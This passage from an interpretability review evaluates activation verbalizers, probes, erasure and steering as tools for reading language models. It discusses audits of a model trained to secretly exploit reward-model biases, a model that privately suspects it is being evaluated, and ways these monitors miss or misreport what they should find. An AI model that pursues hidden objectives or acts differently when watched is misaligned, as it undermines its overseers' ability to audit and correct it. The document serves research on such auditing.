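A faithful reader would score 0 in the last row, because the target had never encountered these people or their invented foods. Any correct answer there must come from the verbalizer. But the scores don't measure how often the verbalizer recognised a person and recalled the right fact, because some correct answers could be guesses. With ten equally common values, a random guess is right 10 percent of the time, and the lowest score, 0.12 for countries, is close to that. If one food were much more common than the others, always naming it would beat random guessing. Patchscopes has 32 chances to answer, and outputs that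 mention three different foods out of ten would include the right one about 30 percent of the time.

Comparing the last two rows avoids most of this difficulty, since the guessing rates should be similar. Neither tool did better when the target knew the facts than when it didn't, so there is no sign that either tool read them. This may be partly because the facts were not easy to read at the tokens Li and colleagues used, since a linear probe they trained on the target's activations averaged only 0.25.

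Another, less damaging explanation for the scores of 0.00 is that correct answers required the verbalizer to write made-up words it had never seen. A tool might detect that an activation encodes some unfamiliar food and still be unable to name it. A fairer test would teach the target new combinations of people and real foods, because any verbalizer can name real foods.

### Evidence that verbalizers can read the target

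Karvonen and colleagues ran such a test by assigning shuffled real-world attributes, such as pizza or the board game mancala, to 100 fictional people and fine-tuning target models on 500 biographies and interviews for each person. The target then read only "My name is" followed by a name, and the oracle had to name one of that person's attributes. They had trained the oracle on activations from the model before this fine-tuning, so the answer was in neither the text nor the oracle's training data.

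On open models, accuracy rose from about 5 percent with an untrained verbalizer to about 14 percent with the full training mixture. Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35 percent. Most attribute values belonged to only three to five of the 100 people, so always giving the same answer would usually score 3 to 5 percent. The oracles seem to have extracted information that existed only in the target's weights, but they missed most of it, since the fine-tuned models answered over 80 percent of open-ended questions correctly. The fine-tuned models' knowledge was fragile, because they were close to chance on yes-or-no versions of the questions.

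Subtracting two models' activations on the same text can largely remove that text as a source of the oracle's answers. Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on bad advice, such as risky financial tips, then gave the original and fine-tuned models a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist. The oracle received only the difference between their activations. An auditing agent that used the oracle's descriptions could typically identify the subject of the fine-tuning, about as well as with an earlier method that needed tuning for each task. The request contains nothing about finance, so the answer could not have come from the input text.

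NLAs have had some success without being asked a question. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found references to Russian in the NLA's explanations well before the prompt mentioned vodka, the first plausible clue. The model still answered in Russian when "vodka" was replaced with "champagne". The explanations led them to suspect faulty training data, and they later found examples that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers. If they had asked an activation oracle whether the model thought the user was Russian, it could have guessed from the question.

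Their audit of a model with a hidden objective is harder to interpret. Samuel Marks and colleagues had earlier trained the model, a version of Haiku 3.5, on documents about an invented Oxford study of biases in reward models, which score answers during training. They had then taught it to exploit those biases in secret. Agents with an NLA could identify this root cause without access to the training data, and some explanations even named the Oxford study. But the NLA had started as a copy of the model already trained on the documents, so the name could have come from the verbalizer's own weights. That may be enough for an auditor who wants to know what the target learned, but it would not show that the target was thinking about the study at that particular token.

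### Why a good reconstruction does not require true statements

The NLA's reward depends only on how well the AR can rebuild the activation. It contains no check on whether the explanation is true, or even whether a person would understand it. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves that no reconstruction score can guarantee that a reader will learn the truth. Let $\pi$ be any reversible way of rewriting texts, such as swapping "dog" and "recipe" everywhere. If the AV applies it and the AR undoes it, then

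$$\mathrm{AR}\bigl(\pi^{-1}(\pi(\mathrm{AV}(h)))\bigr) = \mathrm{AR}(\mathrm{AV}(h))$$

The reconstruction is the same, but a person who reads the explanation now learns that a passage about greyhounds is about recipes.

In practice, the explanations stay close to English because the warm start teaches the AV to use words in their normal sense, and a penalty during reinforcement learning discourages it from moving far from that starting point. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for a private code by paraphrasing explanations, shuffling their points or translating them into French, and the reconstructions got only slightly worse. This is good evidence against a code that depends on exact wording, but it doesn't show that the statements are true, because rewording or translating a statement doesn't change whether it is true.

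In an experiment that Denamganaï cites, researchers had Claude write a related but false description of each text, then started an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B from these descriptions. They otherwise trained the NLA as usual. Claude then judged the claims in the NLA's explanations against 1,000 new texts, calling a claim plausible if it was true of the text.

| | Normal start | Implausible start |
|---|---|---|
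| Variance explained after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Variance explained after full training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after full training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The second NLA ended up reconstructing activations nearly as well as the normal one, although 99.3 percent of its statements were implausible. The reward made its statements slightly more accurate but made the normal NLA's statements less accurate. The truth of an explanation therefore depends heavily on the descriptions used for the warm start.

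One likely reason is that a small part of the explanation carries most of the information. Even when writing nonsense, Claude almost always quoted the last words of the text correctly. An NLA that started from only the final paragraph of each normal description, which covers those last words, reached 0.67. False details can also carry information if they are consistently wrong in the same way. For example, the AR can learn that a claim about a book on exercise usually means the text is an advertisement for exercise equipment.

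Reinforcement learning can undo some effects of the warm start. When Claude ended every description with a call for the destruction of Carthage, the sentence disappeared within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. A sentence that never changes gives the AR no information and uses up limited space. These results come from one small model and 20,000 documents, and even the normal NLA made far more false claims than the one for Opus 4.6.

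### Useful explanations with unsupported claims

In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested the four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models, and measured the usefulness and truth of their explanations separately. To measure usefulness, an automated judge saw only an explanation and answered questions about the text or the target model's behaviour. Another judge assessed truth by comparing each claim in the explanation with the text the target had read.

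The first judge used only the explanations to classify properties of the text, such as topic and tense, with 79 to 86 percent accuracy. It picked the text's true continuation from ten candidates 97 to 99 percent of the time. Yet the text contradicted or did not support 76 to 93 percent of the claims.

An explanation from Qwen's NLA can get details wrong and still help a reader choose the right continuation of a text. One text said that Jonn Hart is a stage name and that his real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation gave his real name as "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". All three are wrong, but a reader still learns from the explanation that the passage is about a performer's real name, and two of the surnames sound like the right one.

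The first judge might have succeeded by recognising the topic alone, so Lek and colleagues added a harder test. They paired similar texts with different answers, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book", and asked the judge who lent the book. They then divided the judge's probability of answering correctly when it read the right explanation by its probability when it read the other text's explanation. The logarithm of this ratio rose from 0.6–1.1 after the warm start to 1.2–2.4 within a few hundred training steps. At 1.2, the right explanation makes the correct answer about 3.3 times as probable, so the explanations contain details specific to their texts.

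When Lek and colleagues trained their own NLAs, false or unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. Both changed over the same training run, so one did not necessarily cause the other. They suspected the reward, because an explanation can add useful information without earning more of it. For example, if an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right, the explanation "horizontal" rules out two of these directions. But the average of left and right is zero, the same as the average of all four, so the AR's best single guess is no closer to the activation and the explanation earns no extra reward.

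Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and rewards explanations that help remove the noise. In the example, "horizontal" now helps because the reconstructor can use it to rule out the vertical directions. Most claims were still false or unsupported, but the share was lower than with their standard NLAs, falling from 84 to 72 percent for Qwen, from 78 to 61 for Gemma and from 81 to 73 for Apertus, with similar usefulness.

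### Is an unsupported claim wrong about the model?

Lek and colleagues say that checking an explanation against the source text does not measure how well it describes the model's internal computation. An NLA's explanation might be that the model plans to end a line of verse with "rabbit", or that it suspects a test. Either could be true of the model without appearing in the text. An NLA is useful for claims like these, since anyone can read the text without one.

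But this defence doesn't cover every unsupported claim. The claim "His real last name is Scott Gellell" is about the passage, and it is wrong. It could still be an accurate report of the model if the model had encoded the wrong name, but the same explanation gives two other names, and the model can't have encoded all three as the correct one. A claim can also be fully supported by the text and still be wrong about the model, which may no longer encode that detail at the token in question.

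Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that false claims in explanations are usually related to the text. Claims about themes were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more often true. They therefore advise users to focus on the themes of explanations. These rules are based on claims that people can check against the text, and nobody knows how well they apply to claims about what the model is thinking.

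For such claims, researchers can still test whether the reports change when they should. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues counted how often explanations suggested that Opus 4.6 thought it was being evaluated. The explanations suggested this for more than 5 percent of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never stated the suspicion. They also suggested it for two of 50 transcripts of ordinary coding work, both of which were conversations about designing evaluations. When the researchers rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more realistic, the rate fell or stayed the same in all eleven.

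We would expect this pattern if the NLA reads the model's suspicions. But the verbalizer is itself a copy of Opus 4.6, and it might recover part of a benchmark question and recognise it. Making the prompt more realistic would then lower the rate regardless of what the target suspected. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reply that a verbalizer with only one activation is less able to draw new conclusions than a model that sees the whole conversation. This is plausible, but they call it speculation.

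Denamganaï tested whether NLAs reveal that a hint in the prompt caused the model's answer, a fact that doesn't depend on the wording of the text. Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B answered multiple-choice questions with the hint and again without it, which showed whether the hint had caused the answer. A linear probe could detect this from the activations. The NLAs' explanations never mentioned the hint, and judges who read them recovered little of the information. An activation oracle and the logit lens did not do much better. No check for unsupported claims would catch the NLAs' omission.

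In another of Denamganaï's tests, judges had to tell a true account of a conversation from fluent alternatives with one or two details changed. On the scoring scale, 0 percent is a baseline with shuffled evidence and 100 percent is a perfect ranking. A language model that read the explanations scored 12 percent for Qwen and about 25 percent for Gemma, compared with 92 to 100 percent when it read the conversation. The explanations were much better at showing which conversation an activation came from. A user can therefore trust them more for the subject of a conversation than for who did what in it.

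### Secret words, confidence and blind spots

The Taboo models from the first section allow a cleaner test because the secret word is in the target's weights, not the prompt. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) tested four oracles on 20 secret words, with 6,000 samples per oracle. Without the activations, an oracle would receive the same input for every word, so it could be right at most 5 percent of the time.

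The researchers compared several ways of getting an answer and a confidence score from the oracle. It could write an answer and then state its confidence from 0 to 100. It could answer 20 times, with the share of matching answers as the confidence. In the method they call forced choice, the oracle wrote nothing, and the researchers compared the probabilities it assigned to the 20 candidate words. The AUROC in the table measures how well each confidence score separates correct answers from wrong ones.

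| Oracle | Accuracy: written | Accuracy: forced choice | AUROC: stated confidence | AUROC: agreement | AUROC: forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 65% | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23% | 53% | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22% | 59% | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43% | 55% | 0.53 | 0.89 | 0.96 |

The oracles' stated confidence is useless for judging whether their answers are correct. Gemma-2-9B wrote "100" nearly every time, and Qwen3.6-27B stated higher confidence on average when it was wrong. Agreement between repeated answers is much more informative, but it measures only how reliable the answers are, so an oracle that always gave the same stereotyped answer would score perfectly.

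A written answer can leave out information that forced choice recovers. Nearly all the wrong written answers named none of the 20 words, and often gave a generic one such as "secret" or "password". In a third to a half of those cases, forced choice still produced the right word. But an auditor who doesn't know what to look for can't use forced choice, because they have no list of words to choose from. Accuracy also depends on the layer. The Qwen3.6-27B oracle was right 41 percent of the time with activations from three quarters of the way through the target's layers, but only 6 percent with activations from halfway.

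*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* found that oracles were less accurate when trained on the model under suspicion than when trained on the original model, though an auditor might hope for the opposite. The paper tested five secret words on Qwen3-8B. For targets trained only on the game and willing to give hints, an oracle trained on the original model named the secret word 94 percent of the time. The rate was 71 percent for oracles trained on a target with a different secret word and 35 percent for those trained on a target with the same secret word.

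The loss was specific to the word. When a target had two secrets, "leaf" and "moon", oracles trained on a "leaf" model tended to miss "leaf" and find "moon", and those trained on a "moon" model did the reverse. The oracles probably learned to disregard the secret because it was present in all the training activations but was never the answer to a training question.

The missing word was still present in the oracle's activations. A linear probe could identify it there, and switching off the oracle's fine-tuning in layers 18 to 23 restored much of the word's probability. The probe result needs some caution, because the probe might have recognised which fine-tuned target the activations came from instead of the word. But the restored probability also supports the conclusion that the fine-tuning interfered with reporting the word. An auditor who specialises an oracle in this way could make it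 unable to report what the audit is looking for.

### A protocol for testing a verbalizer

Validation should start with a text-only baseline, an ordinary copy of the verbalizer that is given the target's full input and the same question. This baseline should be trained to answer at the same length as the verbalizer, so that a token limit doesn't penalise it. By the data-processing inequality, the activation holds no information about properties of the text beyond what is in the text itself, so a verbalizer that only matches the baseline provides no evidence about the target's own knowledge or processing. The test questions should therefore include some whose answers depend on the target's weights. Rewording the questions also helps, since Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple rewordings moved the scores of their question-answering verbalizers by up to 10 points.

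The next check is to run the verbalizer with mismatched activations. For example, the evaluator asks about one person's favourite food while inserting the activations for another, then scores the answer against the first person's favourite. This directly measures how often the verbalizer guesses correctly, including by naming common foods, and it would have settled how to interpret the scores of 0.12 to 0.50 in PersonaQA. For explanations written without a question, the evaluator can swap the explanations of two similar texts, as Lek and colleagues did. A large drop in score shows that the output depends on the activation, but not whether it reflects recovered text or the target's other knowledge.

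To tell whether a verbalizer is reading the target or reporting its own knowledge, Li and colleagues suggest using cases where the two models would give different answers. Researchers can create such cases by planting knowledge. For example, they could teach the target that each of 100 invented people likes one of ten real foods, and teach the verbalizer a different food for each person. If the verbalizer were guessing at random, it would give the target's answer for about 10 people and its own for about 10. If it gives the target's answer for 34 and its own for 11, it is reading the target, and if those numbers are reversed, it is reporting its own knowledge. Before attributing a failure to the verbalizer, researchers should check that the target can answer the questions itself and that a probe can find the answers in the same activations.

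A final check is to vary the verbalizer's starting point. For an NLA, auditors can have two models write the warm-start descriptions, or have one model write two sets with different emphases, and then train an NLA on each set. Claims that appear in only one NLA's output may come from its warm-start descriptions. Auditors should report whether the claims are true separately from the reconstruction score, because the NLA that started from nonsense would have passed on reconstruction alone. For an oracle, they can compare one trained on the original model with one trained on the model under audit. If the target has planted knowledge, at least one verbalizer should start from a copy that never had it.

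## Testing whether the model uses what the tool reads

The model may not use the information a probe finds, even if the probe passes its control tasks, outperforms its baselines and doesn't respond to the obvious correlated concepts. Only intervening on the activations can test whether the model uses that information.

### Idle information

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) gave the first clear demonstration in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*. They trained small networks to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. They trained some networks only on pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Tense never varies in these pairs, so it can't help a network choose an answer. They trained other networks on the same number of ordinary pairs.

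They then trained probes to tell past from present in a separate set of sentences. For one network design, the probe scored 82.9 percent when the network had ordinary training and 82.8 percent when it was trained only on the past tense. Guessing would score 50 percent. Across twelve such comparisons, covering three properties and four designs, the largest drop was 2.6 points. The probes' training and test sentences shared no target words, so memorised words can't explain the result.

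Much of the tense information came from the pretrained word vectors that the networks started with. When Ravichander and colleagues replaced these with random vectors, accuracy in one design fell from 82.5 to 61.4 percent. In another test, networks compared the first letters of two strings, and the researchers inserted "c" into half the strings at random. The inserted letter was irrelevant to the task, but a probe could still detect it with accuracy far above chance. Networks with fewer hidden units retained less of this information.

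These networks were much smaller than current language models, but there is another reason to expect unused information in a large model. Whatever an early layer writes to the residual stream stays there until a later layer cancels it.

### Erasing the concept

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested for use by deleting a property from BERT's activations. They trained a linear probe for the property and removed the directions it relied on. For a single direction $w$ of length 1, this means

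$$h' = h - (w\cdot h)\,w$$

To test whether BERT uses the information a probe reads, researchers trained a probe on BERT's activations, removed the directions the probe used, and trained a new probe on what was left. They repeated this until a new probe's accuracy was within one percentage point of the accuracy of always guessing the most common label. They then had BERT's output layer predict words from the remaining activations.

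Deleting hundreds of directions would damage almost any computation, so the researchers also deleted equal numbers of random directions for comparison. For the results in the table, BERT's input included the word it had to predict, and its accuracy with intact activations was 94 percent.

| Property | Directions deleted | Probe accuracy before | Word accuracy, random directions deleted | Word accuracy, property deleted |
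|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 738 | 76.0 | 12.3 | 7.1 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 585 | 89.5 | 56.5 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 264 | 92.3 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| Named entity | 133 | 93.5 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
| Start of phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
| End of phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 93.9 | 94.3 |

A probe identifies the start of a phrase more accurately than a dependency label, yet deleting the phrase-start information does not harm word prediction. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and importance for word prediction was about 0.09. Six properties are too few to estimate a correlation, but the phrase-boundary result alone shows that high probe accuracy doesn't imply that the model uses the property at the layer probed.

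The result for the 12 parts of speech is the most convincing, because the random deletion lowered accuracy by only 4 points and the real one lowered it by 32. The fall from 94 to 7 percent for dependency labels is much weaker evidence than it looks, because BERT's activations have 768 dimensions and deleting any 738 of them leaves very little. When BERT had to predict a hidden word, the procedure deleted 820 directions, more than the space has, and accuracy was 4.67 percent for both the real and the random deletion. Elazar and colleagues conclude that dependency information is important for word prediction, but their control barely supports this.

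With the word hidden, deleting information about the 12 parts of speech cut accuracy on conjunctions from 78 to 4 percent, but on nouns only from 43 to 34. Predictions such as "and", "of" and "a" changed to "rotate", "say" and "final". This is the specific kind of damage that Harding's criterion for use requires, since a model that can't tell a conjunction from a verb should make such mistakes.

Elazar and colleagues also restored the erased information by attaching a vector encoding the correct label to each activation and retraining the output layer. Accuracy recovered fully for the 12 parts of speech but only to 73.8 percent for dependency labels, so erasing the dependency information had also removed other information.

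If erasure lowers performance more than the random control does, the output depends on something in the deleted directions, which may be the concept or something correlated with it. If erasure doesn't lower performance, the rest of the model doesn't need the information in linear form at that point. The model may have used the information earlier or may recover it. After Elazar and colleagues deleted the 12 parts of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points. Phrase boundaries seemed useless at the last layer, but deleting them from the middle layers affected the prediction of hidden words.

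### Steering along a direction

To steer a model, the experimenter adds a multiple of the direction to the activation:

$$h' = h + \alpha w$$

If steering along a direction changes the output as expected for the concept, the model can respond to that direction, but this doesn't show that the model normally relies on it. For example, in *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), adding one direction reliably changed the language a model wrote in, but removing that direction did not completely erase the language, so the model had other ways to represent it.

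Pushing the activations far enough in almost any direction will change the output, so *Lagged Coupling* (2026) compares the effect of a push with the normal size of the activations' component along the probe direction.

Failure to steer is harder to interpret, because the best direction for reading a concept can be a poor one for changing it. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, $a$ and $b$. The concept raises $a$ by 1 and does not change $b$, but both coordinates contain the same large noise. The best probe computes $a-b$, which cancels the noise. If a later layer computes $a+b$, the concept raises its result by 1. But steering along the probe's direction adds to $a$ and subtracts the same amount from $b$, so the result stays the same. The experimenter would wrongly conclude that the model does not use the concept. The difference between the average activations with and without the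 concept points along $a$ alone, so steering along it would change the result.

The real probes tested in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) also relied partly on directions that predict the concept but hardly affect the model. Restricting them to the directions with the largest effects on later layers lowered median accuracy only from 93.8 to 90.4 percent and substantially improved steering, often to about the level achieved by steering with the difference between class averages.

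This makes results like those of *Representation Without Control* (2026) difficult to interpret. A probe could decode from Gemma's activations whether an earlier gain or loss was realized, but steering along the corresponding direction did not reliably change how much risk the model took. The paper recommends treating causal control as a necessary condition for claims about mechanisms. That is a sensible rule for what people may claim, but failing to steer the model along one direction doesn't show that it doesn't use the information. Gemma's choices also didn't follow the human pattern the experiment tested for, so there may have been no such effect to control.

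As a positive control, *Represented but misread* (2026) also steered along the direction in which the model's own answers vary. If this changes the answers and equally strong steering along the concept's direction doesn't, the failure is more likely due to the concept than to the steering method.

### Swapping values between inputs

A swap replaces part of the activation from one input with the corresponding part from another:

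$$h' = h_{\text{base}} + P\,(h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}})$$

Here $P$ projects onto the directions being tested. A swap usually doesn't require choosing a strength, because the new value comes from a real input. It also tests a more specific prediction than erasure does. In "The boy with the keys … the door", changing the subject from singular to plural should change "locks" to "lock", whereas general damage could produce any word. The Jacobian lens experiment that replaced "spider" with "ant" used the same logic.

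Related methods need no second input because they use a probe to write the opposite value into the model's activations. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes one called AlterRep. Researchers used it to change whether BERT's activations marked a word as part of a relative clause, and BERT's predictions of singular or plural verbs changed in a way that fits English grammar.

A successful swap supports the claim that the model takes the value from those directions at that layer and token. If a swap fails, the model might not use the value, or a copy at a different token might outweigh the one the experimenter changed.

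### When the erasure removes the wrong thing

All these inferences assume that the intervention changed the concept and little else. A probe is a poor guide for such an intervention because, as Kumar and colleagues prove, it can give weight to a nuisance feature without gaining any accuracy. When it does, erasure based on that probe deletes a mixture of the concept and the nuisance feature.

Let $p$ be a person's gender and $m$ their profession, each coded as +1 or −1 on its own coordinate. Suppose the gender probe gives profession half as much weight as gender. Deleting the probe's direction leaves

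$$p' = 0.2p - 0.4m, \qquad m' = 0.8m - 0.4p$$

After erasure, a fifth of the gender signal remains in its original coordinate, and the profession coordinate, which had nothing to do with gender, now depends on it. If a later step uses only the profession coordinate, its output will change, and an experimenter could mistake this for proof that the model was using gender. Because there are only two dimensions, a second round of erasure would remove all the remaining information.

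In experiments by Kumar and colleagues, erasing a concept also removed features of the main task. The more strongly the concept correlated with the task, the more of these features the erasure removed, until the classifier performed no better than chance. Kumar and colleagues name amnesic probing as one of the methods this problem affects.

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) object in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* that this evidence concerns only linear removal, and that it tests whether a retrained classifier could use what remains, whereas a causal test measures what the existing model does. The objection limits how far the experiments generalise, but it doesn't remove the problem with amnesic probing, because the mixing in the example above happens without retraining.

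### Measuring what an intervention changed

Canby and colleagues propose checking the intervention before looking at the model's behaviour. They train separate validation probes on text that played no part in building the intervention, then apply them to the activations before and after. Completeness measures how fully the target property changed, and selectivity measures how little other properties did. (This selectivity has nothing to do with control tasks.)

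For a change from singular to plural, completeness is the probability that the validation probe gives to "plural" afterwards, say 0.9. Suppose that another probe, for the number of the nearest other noun, moves from 80 percent confident in "plural" to 60 percent. Its prediction could have moved by at most 80 points, so selectivity is $1 - 0.2/0.8$, or 0.75. The two combine into a single reliability score, their harmonic mean:

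$$R = \frac{2CS}{C+S} = \frac{2(0.9)(0.75)}{0.9+0.75} \approx 0.82$$

An intervention that did nothing would have perfect selectivity but almost no completeness, so its reliability would be close to zero.

They tested six methods on BERT with sentences like the one about the boy and the keys. All six traded completeness against selectivity, and none was reliable at every layer. Nonlinear methods did better in the early and middle layers, and linear ones in the later layers. At every layer, methods that write in the opposite value were more complete and more reliable than methods that remove the value. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) explains the tradeoff this way: a more powerful intervention may also cause more collateral damage, which makes it difficult to attribute a change in behaviour to the target property.

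The weakness of this scheme is that it uses probes to evaluate edits that were designed with probes. The nonlinear methods search for a small change that switches a probe's output, and such a change might also switch a second probe's output without altering the information the model uses. Canby and colleagues have some evidence against this, since the methods with higher reliability also had larger effects on BERT's behaviour, but they tested only two binary properties. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) has since applied the same scores to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Pythia-70M. Its new method was usually the most reliable of the four it compared, though an older one was more selective on one of the grammar tests.

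### Dormant pathways

A swap can also succeed by activating a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda described this problem in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2023). A network with three hidden units can illustrate it. For an input $x$, the units are $h=(x,\,0,\,x)$ and the output is $2h_2+h_3$, which equals $x$. The first unit doesn't affect the output. The second is dormant, meaning that it could affect the output but is always zero, so the output comes entirely from the third.

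Now swap only the direction $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$, taking its value from a run with $x=5$ and inserting it into a run with $x=1$:

$$(1,0,1)\;\to\;(3,2,1), \qquad \text{output } 2\cdot 2+1=5$$

The swap makes the output exactly what it would be if $x$ were 5 by copying part of the difference between the two inputs from the idle first unit into the dormant one. The output therefore doesn't show that the network stores $x$ along that direction and uses it, although it looks like perfect evidence of this.

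Two checks reveal the problem. The first replaces the first two units entirely, which gives $(5,0,1)$ and an output of 1, so swapping one direction has a larger effect than swapping the whole component that contains it. The second removes the part of the direction that later weights map to zero. This leaves only the second unit, which is zero in both runs, so the effect disappears.

Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues argued in a 2024 reply that the definition of an illusion also covers intuitive and desirable explanations, so the test can reject good ones. They attributed the illusions that Makelov and colleagues found in practice to the way Makelov's team trained and evaluated its directions. The arithmetic of the small network is correct either way. Failing the second check is therefore a good reason to examine a result more closely, but not enough to dismiss it.

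### Tool capacity returns

In the swaps above, the experimenter chose the directions. Another approach trains a map between the activations and the variables of a proposed algorithm, such as "the name that occurred twice". The experimenter translates an activation into these variables, swaps one, translates the result back into an activation and checks whether the model's output changes as the algorithm's output would. Most studies require the map to be linear.

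Denis Sutter and colleagues proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) that without this restriction, a sufficiently flexible map can match any neural network to any algorithm under fairly mild assumptions. One assumption is that different inputs produce different activations. The map can then identify each input from its activation, compute what the algorithm would do after the swap, and return an activation that makes the network give that answer. In one experiment, they used language models with random weights that couldn't do the task, and the models' outputs still matched the algorithm's predictions after every swap.

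This is the problem with powerful probes again. Where a large probe can memorise its labels, a powerful map can carry out the algorithm itself, so a successful intervention reveals little about the network. Causal tests were supposed to settle what probing could not, but once the intervention is itself a trained tool, someone has to ask how much of the result the tool contributed. (Tiago Pimentel, who had argued in 2020 for using the most accurate probe available, is one of the paper's authors.)

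The remedies are also similar. An experimenter can fit the same kind of map to an untrained network, or to an algorithm there is no reason to expect the model to implement, and compare the scores. They can also report how the score changes with the map's complexity. Using only linear maps doesn't guarantee a sound result, since the dormant pathway above needed only one linear direction.

### Readable concepts that behaviour does not follow

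Several studies from 2026 found information that tools could read but that had little influence on behaviour. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) recovered relations between broader and narrower categories from four models, but in Qwen3 14B the corresponding directions only weakly controlled the model's word predictions. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026) compared how well a small Qwen model and a probe answered questions about syntax. On the Chinese questions, the model got 47 percent right and the probe 100 percent, although there were only 16 questions. Klein cites another study of this kind, on logical validity, by Smitha Muthya Sudheendra and Jaideep Srivastava (*When Decodability Is Not Enough*, 2026).

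Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, examined a single truth probe. They told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to give the wrong "True" or "False" answer and used a sparse autoencoder to split its activations into 16,384 features. They ranked the features by how closely they aligned with the probe's direction, and again by how strongly a small change in each would affect the answer. The top 200 features in each ranking had only 22 in common, though chance would give two or three.

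Removing 16 features that ranked highly on both lists flipped 13 percent of the answers, and removing 54 flipped 27 percent. Removing equally large sets that ranked highly only for the probe flipped 6 percent, and removing random sets flipped 1 percent. Part of this gap comes from the design, because the shared features were selected for their predicted effect on the answer and the probe-only features for having no such effect. When Tiwari and colleagues chose the features using half the statements and tested them on the other half, the gap was much smaller, with 12.2 percent of answers flipped against 8.5 percent.

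Earlier work had already shown that the probe's direction as a whole affects behaviour. The study's negative result is limited to identifying the responsible features from the probe's weights alone. Sixteen features chosen by both their weights and how active they were, but not by their effect on the answer, flipped 17.6 percent of answers.

The effective features may also not represent truth. On 800 statements, removing the shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way, and the model became no more accurate. The features may simply promote the word "True". Tiwari and colleagues say instead that removing a truth signal takes away evidence for answering "True", but the model had been told to answer incorrectly, so evidence that a statement is true should have favoured "False". *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026)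 illustrates the general difficulty with a translation example. If every doctor in the data is male, a neuron that causes a masculine translation could represent either "doctor" or "male", and intervening on the neuron won't reveal which. Distinguishing the two requires edited texts, like the biographies with the gender changed.

### Vectors that steer although a lens reads nothing

Nadaf found the opposite dissociation with function vectors. To make one, a researcher averages a model's activations on prompts that contain worked examples of a task, such as giving a word's antonym, and subtracts the average for prompts without examples. Adding this vector to the model's activations on a prompt without examples can make the model perform the task.

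Nadaf tested 12 tasks on six models and expected to find cases where the logit lens could read the answer but steering failed. Only 3 of the 72 task-model combinations fit that description. In 10, steering succeeded although the lens almost never ranked the answer among its top ten tokens at any layer. Even steering vectors that worked more than 90 percent of the time produced incoherent lists of words when passed through the unembedding matrix. These vectors probably encode which operation to perform, which would not be detected by checking the lens output for the answer.

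A simplified tuned lens closed only one of the gaps. A neural-network probe could read the answer in five of the 10 cases, so in those the information was present in a form the lens couldn't read. None of the tools could read the answer in the other five.

This doesn't show that the model used an answer that no tool could read. Nadaf applied the lens to runs without steering, where the model may not have worked out the answer at all. The function vector may have started that computation. The success criteria also differed. For most tasks, steering counted as a success if the answer appeared anywhere in the first few tokens the model wrote, whereas the lens had to find it as the next token. A second comparison, with the lens applied to the steered runs, avoids the first problem. In Mistral, steering made the answer much more readable, but in Llama and Gemma the lens readings hardly changed.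 An auditor using the logit lens to detect steering in Llama could therefore miss it.

The table shows which interpretation each pattern of results supports. "Readable" means the tool beats its controls and baselines, and "effective" means an intervention changes behaviour as predicted and by more than a matched random change does.

| Readable? | Effective? | Reading it supports | What to rule out |
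|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The model can use something the tool reads at this layer and token | A correlated concept, a dormant pathway, or a map that does the work itself |
| Yes | Steering works, but erasure does no harm | The direction can control the behaviour, but the model doesn't depend on it alone | A push far outside the normal range, or incomplete erasure |
| Yes | No, although a positive control works | The information may be idle at this layer and token | Earlier use, copies elsewhere, later recovery, or a direction that suits reading but not steering |
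| No | Yes | The intervention starts a computation, or the model uses a form the tool can't read | A weak tool, readings taken from a different run, or unequal scoring |
| No | No | Neither the presence of the concept nor its use has support | A weak tool combined with a weak intervention |

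## Comparing several tools on several concepts in one matrix

If a probe, a lens and a verbalizer all give high anger scores to the same messages, that is some evidence that they measure anger. The evidence is much weaker if each tool also gives those messages high scores for threats, medicine and every other concept. The multitrait-multimethod matrix shows both the agreement between tools and the overlap between concepts in one table. Campbell and Fiske found that psychologists usually published only part of such a table, such as one trait measured by two methods, which hid how poor many tests were.

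### Campbell and Fiske's four criteria

Each row and column of the matrix stands for a score for one trait measured by one method. Three traits and three methods give nine scores and 36 correlations between them. Nine of these correlations are between scores for the same trait from different methods, nine are between scores for different traits from the same method, and 18 are between scores that differ in both. The diagonal holds each score's reliability.

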